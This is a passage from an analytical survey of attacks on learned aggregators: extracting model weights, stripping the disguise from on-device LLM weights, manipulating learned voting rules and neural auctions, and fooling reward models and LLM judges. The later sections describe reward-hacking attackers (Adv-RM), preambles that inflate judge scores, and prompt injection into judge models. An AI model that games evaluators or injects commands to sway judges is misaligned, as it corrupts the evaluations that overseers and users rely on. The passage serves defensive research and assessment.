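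Extra access doesn't guarantee the attacker success either. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), the attacker had access to gradients, the activity of hidden neurons and some of the target's parameters, and then trained copies on the target's answers. Her two rebuilt CIFAR-10 networks agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time. But the largest networks completely recovered from their decisions alone grew from four hidden neurons in 2024 to about 100 in 2026.

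### Protected copies on users' devices

An attacker with a protected copy can do far better. A company that runs its model on customers' phones or computers has to put the weights there in some form. Some designs keep the true weights in a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that the device's owner can't inspect. This environment is too slow to run a whole language model, so the ordinary processor does the heavy multiplication with disguised weights. The weights may be disguised by shuffling the columns of each table of weights, rescaling them, or adding numbers that the protected part can subtract later.

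Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, attacked five published methods of disguising a model's weights, and a combination of them. Some designs change the disguise regularly, so the device's owner can record several disguised versions of the same weights. The owner also has the public model from which the company built its private one. The researchers compared these to remove most of the disguise, then trained the result on at most 1% of the task's data. They tested language and image models with 86 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The largest had about 15,000 times as many parameters as the biggest network in the table that an attacker fully recovered from queries.

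Their measure of attack performance compares the copy with what the attacker could have built without the disguised weights:

$$\text{relative performance} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the copied model}}{\text{accuracy of the public model trained on the same 1\% of data}}.$$

After this training, the public model averaged 62.5% accuracy. The copies averaged about 90%, or 1.45 times as much, and an attacker who started from the true weights got 91.1%, or 1.46 times as much, so the disguises gave almost no protection. The ratio measures how well a copy performs the private model's task, not how often it helps someone fool that model. It can't exceed 1.6 here because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

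An attacker who used the disguised weights without removing the disguise got only about 40%, which is worse than ignoring the weights altogether. A designer who tested only that attack would have concluded that the disguise worked very well. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that lowers the average ratio to 1.00, but they tested it only against their existing attack and don't claim it would withstand an attack designed to defeat it.

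In August 2021, Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash, a network that turns a photograph into a short fingerprint, to check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before they were uploaded to iCloud. Within two weeks, a developer had found a version of the network in software already on people's devices and published a way to extract it. Others soon produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this wasn't the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch false matches. It postponed the plan that September, largely because of privacy objections, and abandoned it in December 2022.

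Operators have less reason to run a learned aggregator on participants' devices, since they have to bring the ballots together anyway. The file containing the weights can still leak through an employee, a contractor or the hosting company. Someone who copies the file doesn't need to query the model, and the number of weights makes little difference.

### What makes extraction harder

Limiting queries does the most to prevent exact recovery, and a public vote limits them automatically. If each election counts as one decision query, the most query-efficient decision-only recovery in the table would take about 5 billion elections. Exact recovery also requires the attacker to choose the whole input, but a voter chooses only her own ballot. Users of rating sites and bidders in auctions also control only their own part of the input, although these systems produce many more results.

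Coarse outputs also make withheld weights harder to rebuild. The 2024 decision-only paper lists five levels of output, from the top label alone to the raw numbers, which make the attacker's task easiest. An election that announces only the winner is at the safest level. Publishing every candidate's exact probability would be nearly as revealing as publishing the raw numbers, because the differences between the raw numbers can be calculated from the logarithms of the probabilities. Adding randomness makes queries less informative but doesn't stop imitation. One of the attackers in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) repeats each query five times and keeps the most common answer, so a budget of 102,400 queries covers at most 20,480 different inputs.

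An imitator also has to know which inputs produced each output. If the operator keeps the ballots secret, the imitator can learn much less from past results, though tallies or opinion polls may supply some of the missing information. Many public votes have this protection, but an operator loses it by publishing anonymised ballots so that outsiders can check the count.

Monitoring isn't useful in a public vote, because casting one ballot per election doesn't look suspicious and ballot secrecy may prevent anyone from linking a voter's ballots over time. Monitoring is more useful if the operator also runs a service for trying out ballots, where the billions of queries needed for exact recovery would stand out far more than the few hundred needed for a rough imitation. Training the network to resist extraction seems less dependable. Kurian and Aysu proposed the first such defence against exact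 recovery, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents an attack that breaks it.

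## Experiments on learned voting rules and learned auctions

A participant who can't rebuild a network's weights may still find a profitable misreport. To measure how much the weights would help her, a researcher could give one learned voting rule's weights to some attackers but not others and compare their gains. No published study appears to have done this. The experiments on voting either give the weights to every attacker or use rules that everyone knows. One team working on auctions came closer by computing misreports on one network and trying them on another, though for a different reason.

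### A voting network trained against strategic voters

Li and colleagues trained their graph network to choose candidates who do well on one of three measures of welfare: the sum of the voters' utilities, their product, or the utility of the worst-off voter. They tested it against their strategy network, which takes in what a strategic voter knows and returns a ballot. They trained the strategy network to find ballots that benefit that voter, using gradients passed through the frozen voting network.

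The strategic voters all use the same network, which learns a way of voting that benefits them on average across many simulated elections rather than searching for the best ballot in one particular election. On average, 20% of the voters in each election submit the network's ballots, and the rest vote honestly.

The strategic voters had one of three levels of information. In the private condition, each voter knows only her own utilities. In the public condition, she knows everyone's. In the results condition, she learns what the outcome would be if everyone voted honestly. Li and colleagues combined each of these with three training arrangements:

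| Arrangement | Voting network | Strategy network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-freeze | Trained on honest ballots, then frozen | Trains against the frozen network |
| Robust-train | Starts from the same network and keeps training | Trains at the same time |
| Robust-freeze | The network that robust-train produced, now frozen | A new one trains against it |

Strategic voting lowered welfare on all three measures, and strategic voters gained even when they knew only their own utilities. Training the voting network against strategic voters helped. In the private condition, a new strategy network did no better against the frozen, hardened rule than the one trained alongside it. In the public condition, the hardened rule remained robust in six of nine experimental settings, but in some of the others it did worse than a rule trained without strategic voters. In the results condition, the hardened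 rule was still partly exploitable once frozen, which Li and colleagues connect with Gibbard's theorem.

Seeing the honest outcome in the results condition seems to have made the difference, which is odd because a voter in the public condition, who has the weights and knows everyone's utilities, could run the network herself to find it. But the strategy network has to produce a ballot in one pass, and it apparently didn't learn to reproduce the voting network's calculation within that pass. An operator who withholds the weights but runs the network on pre-election poll data and publishes the result would be giving voters roughly the same information as the results condition.

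The attack was probably also weaker than one that made full use of the network's weights. An attacker with the weights can search for the best ballot in a particular election, or across her guesses about how others will vote, and this should find more manipulations than a general voting strategy does.

When the two networks kept training together, welfare stayed high even in the results condition. Li and colleagues compare this to an operator who adjusts the rule after each election. The strategy network always had access to the current weights, so secrecy doesn't explain the high welfare. This success may be hard to repeat in practice because the voting network learned from the voters' true utilities, which a real operator never sees. Li and colleagues also simulated only single elections and lacked the computing power to explore different shares of strategic voters.

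### Manipulators who know the rule but not the ballots

An operator can keep the ballots secret instead of the rule. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes to manipulate eight well-known voting methods. The elections had 3 to 6 candidates and 5 to 21 voters, one of whom was the manipulator. Each network received her utilities and one of six summaries of how everyone would vote if they were honest:

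- the number of first choices for each candidate
- the order of the candidates by first choices
- which candidate beats which in head-to-head majorities
- the margins of those majorities
- the order of the margins by size
- the winner or winners.

A small example shows how a summary can be enough. Five people use the Borda count, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, and draw lots to settle ties. One of them values A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0. She knows only that B beats A, B beats C and A beats C. The other four ballots could be either of these, among many others:

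| The other four ballots | Points if she votes ABC | Points if she votes ACB | Her gain from ACB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAC, BAC, ABC, CBA | A 6, B 7, C 2 | A 6, B 6, C 3 | 0.20 |
| BCA, CBA, BAC, ACB | A 5, B 6, C 4 | A 5, B 5, C 5 | −0.07 |

The misreport gives A an even chance of winning in the first case and creates a three-way tie in the second. If she thinks the two cases equally likely, she expects to gain about 0.07 by misreporting. If she knew the margins as well, she could tell the cases apart, because B leads C by three votes in the first and by one in the second. The margins determine every candidate's Borda total, so under this method knowing them is as useful to her as seeing the ballots.

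Holliday and colleagues measure success in the same way, as the voter's gain in expected utility divided by the difference between her utilities for her best and worst candidates. They compare each network with an ideal manipulator who sees every ballot and always submits the best possible ranking. They also used three ways of generating elections: independent random utilities, a "spatial" model that places voters and candidates on a plane, and a model in which voters' rankings cluster around a common one. The methods differed widely:

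| Voting method | How it chooses | How networks with limited information did |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Points by rank | Gained a lot, and even fairly small networks learned to manipulate it |
| Plurality | Most first choices | Gained a lot; the order of the candidates was about as useful as the exact counts |
| Black's | A candidate who beats all others, or else the Borda winner | Shared some of Borda's weakness |
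| Instant Runoff | Repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices | Gained little, but the honest winner alone gave them 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat | Gained little; lost or barely gained when they knew only the honest winner |
| Split Cycle | Drops the weakest majority in each cycle and elects whoever is then unbeaten | Same as Minimax |
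| Nanson | Repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores | Gained in two of the three kinds of election, but not in spatial ones |
| Stable Voting | Settles ties left by Split Cycle | With six candidates, barely gained with 11 voters but gained more with 10 |

In spatial elections, even the best networks did not learn to manipulate Minimax or Split Cycle profitably. As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator gained more, but the networks captured a shrinking share of that gain. Borda and Black's were the only rules for which exact margins were substantially more useful than knowing who beats whom. With six candidates, first-choice counts were almost useless except against plurality.

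Based on these figures, an operator who reveals only the likely winner under Minimax gives a lone manipulator almost no advantage. Keeping individual ballots secret under Borda protects very little if the operator publishes the head-to-head results. These findings don't depend on weights, because all eight voting methods are public.

Training the networks relied on knowing the rule, however. To label one training election, Holliday and colleagues needed the result of every ranking the manipulator could submit, which is 6 rankings with three candidates and 720 with six. Training took about 600 steps on average, with 512 elections in each. If every step used new elections, training required 1.8 million results for three candidates and 221 million for six. Anyone can compute these for a public rule. If the rule were a withheld network that answered 1,800 queries a minute, an attacker would need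 about 17 hours for three candidates and 85 days for six, so she would probably train a surrogate instead.

Hiding the ballots and hiding the weights are therefore separate protections, and an attacker can get past one without touching the other. The experiments cover the combinations unevenly:

| | Attacker knows the other ballots or bids | Attacker has limited knowledge of them |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows the rule or has the weights | The ideal manipulator; Li and colleagues' public condition; regret searches on auctions | Holliday and colleagues' networks; Li and colleagues' private condition |
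| Attacker has neither | Misreports borrowed from another auction network | No experiment found |

The empty cell is the case of an ordinary voter in a secret ballot, who can see neither the network nor the other ballots. The losses from not knowing the rule and not knowing the ballots may not be additive, since knowing the exact rule doesn't much help a voter who has little idea of the other ballots.

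### Copying a voting rule from its winners

Past results are the obvious source for building a surrogate for a withheld voting rule. An experiment by Li and colleagues bears on this, although they intended it as a test of their architecture. They trained graph networks on simulated elections labelled with the winner under a known rule, then checked how often the networks picked the rule's winner in new elections. The synthetic tests had 100 voters and 20 candidates. The other tests used a survey of voters in Grenoble during the 2017 French presidential election, with 5 candidates, and film ratings from the site MovieLens, with 10.

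| Rule | Synthetic elections | Grenoble | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plurality | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | 78% | 92% | 89% |
| Minimax | 70% | 92% | 90% |
| Single transferable vote | 49% | 95% | 87% |

With one winner, single transferable vote is essentially Instant Runoff. Borda is thus the easiest of these rules to copy and one of the easiest to manipulate, while Instant Runoff and Minimax are harder to copy and to manipulate. Anil and Bao's networks, trained for total welfare, nearly always chose the Borda winner. A network with this very common objective may therefore be easy to copy and worth manipulating, in which case keeping its weights secret would offer little protection.

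Despite the high scores on real data, a surrogate could still be wrong in close elections, the only ones in which one voter can change the result. A network that picks the right winner 90% of the time probably makes most of its mistakes there. Li and colleagues also generated up to 100,000 training elections, far more than any real body could hold, so an outsider could match that number only by simulating elections under a rule she had already guessed.

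Some voters may not need a surrogate model or gradients to find an effective strategic ballot. In the Grenoble survey, people marked each candidate on a continuous line and tended to use the extremes, which works best when a rule adds up scores. Li and colleagues suspect that this was already strategic.

A direct experiment on a learned rule wouldn't be difficult to score. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model receives its preferences, everyone else's ballots and a public voting rule, then casts a vote. A program tries every possible ballot to determine whether a profitable misreport exists and which one is best. The planned study has 600 elections, five rules and 9,600 responses, but Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues haven't yet reported how any language model performs. Their scoring distinguishes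 attackers who find the best misreport, find a profitable one that isn't the best, try and fail, or misreport when honesty was best. Researchers could use the same scoring to compare attackers who have a learned rule's weights with attackers who have a surrogate.

### RegretNet and the search for the best misreport

Economists know how to earn the most revenue from selling a single item when bidders must have no reason to lie, but they have no general solution for several items. Dütting and colleagues introduced RegretNet, an auction trained to approximate one.

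It takes in a table of bids, with a row for each bidder and a column for each item. One network gives the probability $z_{ij}$ that bidder $i$ receives item $j$, and includes a dummy bidder so that an item can remain unsold. The other gives a fraction $\hat p_i$ between 0 and 1, and the bidder pays that fraction of what she is expected to receive, valued at her own bids $b_{ij}$:

$$p_i = \hat p_i \sum_j z_{ij} b_{ij}.$$

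An honest bidder therefore never pays more than her expected value. But the formula gives her a reason to bid low. Suppose she values two items at 0.8 and 0.4, is certain to get the first and has an even chance of the second, and pays a fraction of 0.7. Her expected value is 1.0, so she pays 0.7 and her utility is 0.3. If she cuts her bid for the first item to 0.7 and the networks' outputs don't change, she pays 0.63 and her utility rises to 0.37. A well-trained auction has to respond to the lower bid by giving her less or charging a higher fraction, so that she gains nothing.

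Regret measures how much a bidder could gain by misreporting. During training, an inner loop searches for each bidder's best misreport, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to raise revenue and reduce what those misreports gain. The designer has to decide how heavily to penalise regret. Settings tuned for one bidder and two items reduced RegretNet's revenue by about 30% when Rahme and colleagues used them for five bidders and ten items. In *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) instead let the designer set a regret budget as a share of revenue, and their method adjusts the penalty automatically to meet it. They also introduced RegretFormer, which replaces RegretNet's layers with attention, the mechanism that large language models use.

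Even a small regret budget can let an auction earn more than any truthful auction could. With one bidder and two items, each worth between 0 and 1, no truthful auction can earn more than 0.55 on average. With a regret budget of 0.1% of revenue, Ivanov and colleagues' three networks earned between 0.571 and 0.586. The extra revenue depends on bidders bidding truthfully even when they could gain by lying. The auctioneer therefore has a financial reason to keep bidders from finding profitable misreports, and might try to do so by withholding the network's weights.

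The sums involved can be larger than the regret suggests. Rahme and colleagues cite a theorem for auctions with one bidder, by which the designer can turn an auction with revenue $P$ and regret $R$ into one with no regret and revenue

$$(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{R})^2.$$

RegretFormer has revenue of 0.571 and regret of 0.00075. After this conversion, its revenue would be at least 0.530, so removing this small regret could cost the auctioneer up to 7% of revenue.

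### Regret that the usual searches miss

A weak search for misreports can understate a network's regret. Ivanov and colleagues used 50 gradient steps to look for misreports during training and 1,000 when they checked the finished networks. Across three networks, five auction sizes and two budgets, measured regret was higher in the check in 26 of the 30 cases. The increase was usually modest, but for RegretNet with three bidders, ten items and the tighter budget, regret rose from 0.9 to 3.7 times the budget. The check also used new auctions, which may be why regret fell in the other four cases.

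You and colleagues showed that more steps may not be enough. They took the search settings that the designers of three auction networks had chosen and applied each to all three networks, with three bidders and ten items:

| Network | Regret with RegretNet's search | Regret with ALGnet's search | Regret with RegretFormer's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 0.0048 | 0.0016 | 0.0039 |
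| RegretFormer | 0.0106 | 0.1440 | 0.0052 |

ALGnet's search uses 300 starts and 300 steps, far fewer than RegretNet's, and each step is a hundredth of the size. It found the least regret on two of the networks but by far the most on the third, RegretFormer, probably because RegretFormer has narrow regions of profitable bids that larger steps jump over. Someone with the weights would therefore benefit from trying several kinds of search, and a designer who tries only one can easily report a regret that is much too low.

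You et al. built an improved search that starts from good bids for single items, and it found still more regret. With two bidders and two items, RegretFormer's measured regret rose from 0.0006 to 0.022. With three bidders and ten items, measured regret rose from 0.0002 to 0.0048 for CITransNet, an auction network that also takes in information about the bidders and items. RegretNet's measured regret increased little or not at all at any size tested.

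On ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, a black-box attack beat a white-box one. The gradient-free search for a single item's bid gained 0.0022, while the gradient search used by ALGnet's designers found a regret of 0.0016.

### Misreports borrowed from another network

RegretFormer earned more than its rivals at a similar regret, and Ivanov and colleagues wanted to know whether it was a better auction or whether profitable misreports were harder to find on it. They tested this with "cross-misreports", computing the best misreports they could find on one network and submitting them to another. If misreports from another network gained more on RegretFormer than the ones found on RegretFormer itself, its regret estimate would be too low. They found no sign that RegretFormer's regret had been underestimated.

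The same numbers can also be read, apparently for the first time, as a transfer experiment. Misreports computed on the target network are a white-box attack, while those computed on a separately trained network are an attack that a bidder could carry out with a surrogate and no queries to the target. The third network in the comparison, EquivariantNet, treats all bidders alike and all items alike. The table gives the white-box attack's gain, averaged over bidders, and the gain from the transferred misreports as a percentage of it.

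| Bidders and items | Target | Gain with the target's weights | Borrowed from RegretNet | Borrowed from EquivariantNet | Borrowed from RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | RegretNet | 0.00079 | – | 54% | 94% |
| 1 and 2 | EquivariantNet | 0.00071 | 144% | – | 182% |
| 1 and 2 | RegretFormer | 0.00092 | 83% | 50% | – |
| 2 and 5 | RegretNet | 0.00149 | – | 44% | 40% |
| 2 and 5 | EquivariantNet | 0.00142 | 53% | – | 50% |
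| 2 and 5 | RegretFormer | 0.00109 | 82% | 110% | – |
| 3 and 10 | RegretNet | 0.00198 | – | 18% | 6% |
| 3 and 10 | EquivariantNet | 0.00168 | 21% | – | 8% |
| 3 and 10 | RegretFormer | 0.00222 | 80% | 80% | – |

The result for RegretNet with three bidders and ten items is the best evidence here that withholding weights can protect an aggregator. A bidder without the weights would have made only 6% or 18% of the available gain. The white-box figure also looks reliable in this case, because You and colleagues found almost as much regret in RegretNet with a single-start search as with a far more intensive one.

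Misreports borrowed from a surrogate probably do badly against RegretNet because the errors that remain after training are small and differ from one network to another. The outer loop of training removes the misreports that the inner loop finds, presumably starting with obvious ones such as bidding a little low on everything. With more items, the errors can differ in more ways, which would explain why transfer gets worse as the auction grows. Voting rules are different because no training can remove every profitable misreport, and a surrogate is likely to share those that follow from the rule's general behaviour.

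RegretFormer's 80% may partly reflect a failure of secrecy. Misreports from two quite different networks gained the same 0.00178, as they might if RegretFormer had a broad weakness that many misreports can exploit. But the 80% also depends on the strength of the white-box attack, which used a single starting point. With the same number of bidders and items, You and colleagues found a regret of 0.366 in RegretFormer, though they seem to have tested a separately trained copy, so the figures don't combine exactly. If the regret of Ivanov and colleagues' network was close to that, the borrowed misreports gained about 0.5% of what was available, and the weights would have greatly helped an attacker who searched more thoroughly.

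The white-box search must have failed for EquivariantNet with one bidder and two items. Misreports from RegretFormer gained 0.00129, so EquivariantNet's true regret is at least that high, but the gradient search on EquivariantNet itself found little more than half that amount. The search had probably stopped at a misreport that no small change could improve. The difference is about three times the typical variation between training runs, so it is unlikely to be chance.

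Ivanov and colleagues found the same fault on a larger scale when they trained each network on ten auction sizes at once. At every size, misreports taken from other networks produced more regret in EquivariantNet than its own misreports did, up to five times as much. The researchers concluded that its unusually high revenue came from undetected regret. In the same experiment, with three bidders and seven items, misreports from the other networks produced only 36% and 18% of RegretFormer's measured regret, so its 80% figure doesn't hold across training conditions.

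All these gains are tiny. With three bidders and ten items, a RegretNet bidder paid about 1.9 on average, and knowing the weights would have improved her result by roughly a thousandth of that. The attackers also knew everyone else's bids and trained their surrogates on valuations from the same distribution as the target's, advantages a real bidder might lack. But they couldn't query the target, and they never used a surrogate with the same architecture. In Hong and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, attacks transferred much better when the surrogate and target shared an architecture, so a bidder who trained her own RegretNet might do considerably better than 18%.

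A second test gave the attacker something closer to query access. Ivanov and colleagues trained "student" networks to imitate RegretFormer's allocations and payments on both honest bids and misreports, then tried the misreports that worked best against the students on RegretFormer itself. This resembles building a surrogate from score queries, though it would take a great many queries, since the ordinary networks were trained on 640,000 sets of valuations.

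With three bidders and ten items, misreports from a RegretNet student gained 108% of what the white-box attack found, and those from an EquivariantNet student gained 93%. Both were higher than the 80% from networks that had never seen RegretFormer's outputs. But with one bidder and two items, the EquivariantNet student's misreports gained only 27%, compared with 50% for those from an independent EquivariantNet. As before, the weak white-box search makes all these percentages doubtful.

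The students were also much easier to exploit than the network they copied. With three bidders and ten items, misreports found using the RegretNet student gained a bidder 0.027 on the student but only 0.0026 on the original. A bidder who relied on such a copy would therefore expect about ten times the gain she actually got.

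## Experiments on reward models, judge models and consensus writers

Reward models, judge models and models that write group statements take in text instead of bids or rankings. An attacker has far more texts than ballots to search through, but she can also put an argument or a command to the model, which a ballot doesn't allow. Researchers have attacked these systems much more often than learned voting rules. Several teams tried the same attack on more than one model, so their results help show how well a surrogate can stand in for the target.

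### One score from many people's comparisons

To train a reward model, developers show annotators a prompt $x$ and two answers and ask which is better. The network gives each answer a score $R$, and training adjusts the weights so that preferred answers $y_w$ tend to score higher than rejected answers $y_\ell$. The usual objective is the Bradley–Terry loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_\ell)\big)\right],$$

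where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the gap between two scores into a predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first answer. If seven annotators in ten prefer one answer to another, the loss is lowest when it scores about 0.85 more.

Suppose five annotators compare every pair of three answers, A, B and C. Three of them rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. A wins six comparisons, B wins seven and C wins two. The scores with the lowest loss are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, though only the differences between scores matter. The model therefore puts B first and predicts that 58% of annotators will prefer B to A, although 60% of them preferred A.

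This happens because the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If everyone compares every pair, the scores rank the answers by comparisons won, which is the Borda order. A reward model is therefore an aggregator in much the same sense as a voting network, and annotators can manipulate it by ranking falsely, as voters can under Borda. If one of the three annotators who favour A falsely ranks C above B, A and B tie. If two of them do so, A gets the highest score. They don't need access to the model's weights, only a rough idea of what the other annotators think.

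In practice, each annotator sees only a few comparisons, and a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. The person who writes the text being scored can therefore also attack the model, because text unlike anything in the training data can get a high score it doesn't deserve.

### An attacker trained on scores alone

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker, Adv-RM, built to find such text. Adv-RM is a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, that writes answers to prompts. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answer that received a high reward.

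A high score may simply mean that the answer is good. Adv-RM therefore uses a second reward model as a check. Write $R_1$ for the target's score, $R_2$ for the second model's score and $T(x)$ for the target's average score on ordinary answers to the same prompt. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T(x),\\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

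The constant $C$ makes the second case worse than the first, so the attacker has to pass the threshold before anything else counts. After that, it gets the most reward by writing answers that the second model scores very low, because Bukharin and colleagues weighted that model's score about ten times as heavily as the target's.

The first test of Adv-RM used an existing reward model in place of human annotators, so that the results could be checked against it. The target model was trained on this original model's preferences. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacking answer above another answer that the original model scored higher. A stricter definition required the attacking answer to score above average on the target and to be among the worst on the original. Adv-RM succeeded on 100% of test prompts under both definitions. The most successful of the four baselines, which replaced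 words with synonyms, succeeded on 18.8% under the first definition and none under the second.

They then attacked three leading reward models. Four human annotators compared the attacking answers with ordinary ones, without knowing which method had produced each answer. Two large language models made the same kind of comparison.

| Target | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge | Best baseline, human judges | Text that scored too well |
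|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% | Repetition of the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% | Nonsense in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% | Writing without punctuation |

Bukharin and colleagues report a success rate of over 80%, which slightly overstates the result for the largest model. Each human figure rests on about 50 pairs. The figure for Llama 405B as judge is only 24%, whereas people judged the same kind of attack successful 83% of the time. A case counted towards the 24% only if Llama chose the ordinary answer in both orders of presentation. In the other 76% of cases, it either chose the attacking answer at least once or reached no clear verdict, so the attacking text may have misled the judge as well as the target.

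The attacking model never used the target's gradients. Its training used gradients through its own weights and needed only a score from the target for each answer it tried. Training used batches of 64, so every hundred steps took at least 6,400 scores. An operator could block this attack by returning no scores, unless the attacker had a good surrogate. Publishing the target's weights would help an attacker mainly by letting her score as many answers as she liked in private.

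A participant who only wants a high score could also leave out the second model, since she has no reason to avoid good answers. Bukharin and colleagues tried something similar as a baseline, training an ordinary chatbot against the target for three times the usual number of steps. Its answers were often of high quality, with oddities such as excessive formatting. They counted most of these answers as failed attacks, but the answers might still serve the participant's purpose.

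Retraining repaired the faults, at least against this attacker. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as preferred and an attacking answer marked as rejected, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds of attack and retraining, Adv-RM no longer worked. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%, and chatbots trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before they began to exploit it. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

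The repaired models faced the same attack that had supplied their new training examples, so a different attack might still succeed. But because nobody thinks nonsense deserves a high score, developers can train models not to give it one without giving up anything they want, which they can't do for strategic ballots.

### Odd text and shared tastes

Attacks found by Adv-RM mostly worked only on the model they came from. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer for the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This suggests that a writer without access to the target's scores could do little to fool it.

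Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, got a different result when they attacked judge models. They trained a small language model to write a preamble, a set of extra instructions that a chatbot receives before each question. The chatbot then answered, and a judge model scored the answer from 1 to 10. That score was the small model's reward. Only the small model was trained, and the judge never saw the preamble. This attack also used only scores.

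They trained it on one judge, Command R+, and then had three other judges score the answers. For comparison, they took the same chatbot's ordinary answers and added a fixed phrase that earlier researchers had built word by word to raise a judge's scores.

| Judge | No attack | Trained preambles | Fixed phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (used in training) | 7.29 | 7.93 | 7.41 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 | 7.33 |
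| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 | 6.06 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 | 8.94 |

The preambles raised the scores given by all three new judges, with gains roughly half to three-quarters as large as with the judge used in training. The fixed phrase lowered the scores. The preambles transferred less well on another benchmark, scored from 0 to 100, where they gained 3.5 points with the training judge and 1.2 with GPT-4.

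The answers hadn't improved. Human experts rated them 6.24 on average, compared with 6.22 without the attack, and accuracy in mathematics and reasoning fell from 45.9% to 44.2%. But the attacked answers set out their reasoning in separate paragraphs with clear headings, and Alazraki and colleagues suggest that this layout may be the only reason for the higher scores.

If that's right, the attack transferred because it exploited a bias that the judges share. Different companies train their models on similar text and similar human comparisons, and people probably tend to prefer well-organised answers. A bias towards text without punctuation is more likely to be an accident of one model's training. The three faults in the reward models were all different and misreports transferred poorly to RegretNet, which both fit this explanation.

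Fluency probably matters too. Both the trained preambles and the fixed phrase targeted a judge's score, but the preambles could affect it only through a normal chatbot's answers. A filter for improbable sequences of words caught 96% of the answers with the fixed phrase but only 10% of those written with preambles. Human reviewers suspected 14% of the preamble answers, compared with 12% of untouched ones. The preambles themselves could be repetitive or even meaningless, so it seems that only the text that reaches the judge has to read normally.

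The difference also arises partly from how Adv-RM selects attacks. It rewards the attacker for answers that a second reward model scores low, and when the target was Skywork or Nemotron 340B, the second model was Nemotron 70B. The method therefore discarded attacks that would have transferred to Nemotron 70B. An attacker who wanted her text to work on an unknown model would instead look for answers that both models scored highly. The lack of transfer from Nemotron 340B to Nemotron 70B is almost no evidence of how well her attacks would transfer.

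The gains also differ in size. Exploiting a shared bias toward headings raised scores by 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 10 on judges that the attacker had never queried, whereas Adv-RM could make nonsense score higher than a sensible answer. A writer without access to the target may be limited to the smaller gain, though it could be enough if the competing texts are close in quality.

### Fifteen attacks compared by access

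Judge models are often general-purpose language models instructed to score text, so an attacker can also try prompt injection, putting commands in a text that the model is only supposed to assess. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared 15 attacks on judge models, including several prompt injections.

Eight of the attacks used no information from the judge. Six of these added fixed wording adapted to the task and the form of judging, and the other two submitted an empty or endlessly repeated answer. Three attacks rewrote the text based on the judge's feedback, and one used the judge's output probabilities. The remaining three used gradients or probabilities from a model the attacker had, which wasn't necessarily the judge.

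In the main comparison, four open models judged translations. One fixed template, which combines several kinds of injected text, was the strongest attack on every judge. It raised a poor translation's score in 94.55% of cases. When judges chose between the poor translation and a good reference translation, they failed to choose the reference 51.06% of the time. Attacks guided by feedback were the strongest of the search methods. Those that used gradients or searched the vocabulary transferred badly, and after adjustment for changes in text quality, they lowered the average score on all four judges.

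The attack that required the least access did best. This is weak evidence about how much access to the weights helps an attacker, since the gradient attacks had a small, fixed budget and may have run on a different model from the one they targeted. The two headline figures are also easy to misread, because the first counts any increase in the adjusted score, however small, and the second includes mistakes that the judge would have made without an attack.

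The ten judges tested included models with published weights and models with withheld weights. Seven attacks had an average success rate of 82.8% against GPT-5, whose weights OpenAI withholds, and 92.1% against gpt-oss-120B, whose weights it publishes. They succeeded less often, at 62.3%, against JudgeLM-13B, a much smaller published model trained specifically for judging. But they changed GPT-5's scores less than JudgeLM's, by an average of about 1.2 points out of 10 compared with 1.7. The models differ in too many ways for these figures to isolate the effect of publishing weights, but the figures don't suggest that withholding weights makes a judge safe from attacks that use fixed wording.

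The instructions that surround the text strongly affected how often attacks succeeded. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, one attack succeeded 6.7% of the time under one published set of instructions, never under a second and 73.3% of the time under a third. An operator can keep these instructions secret even if anyone can download the weights, and can change them easily. Li, Xu and colleagues improved the instructions one component at a time and cut the same attack's success rate against another judge, Mistral 7B, from 96.3% to 14.2%. They tuned the instructions on a single attack and one language pair, and the benefit mostly carried over to other attacks and language pairs.

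One filter broke the text into unusual fragments before the judge read it. This cut the average success of attacks to 17% but preserved only 30% of the judge's normal performance. Another filter, which had a separate language model screen each text, left success at 27% and blocked a third of the harmless texts.

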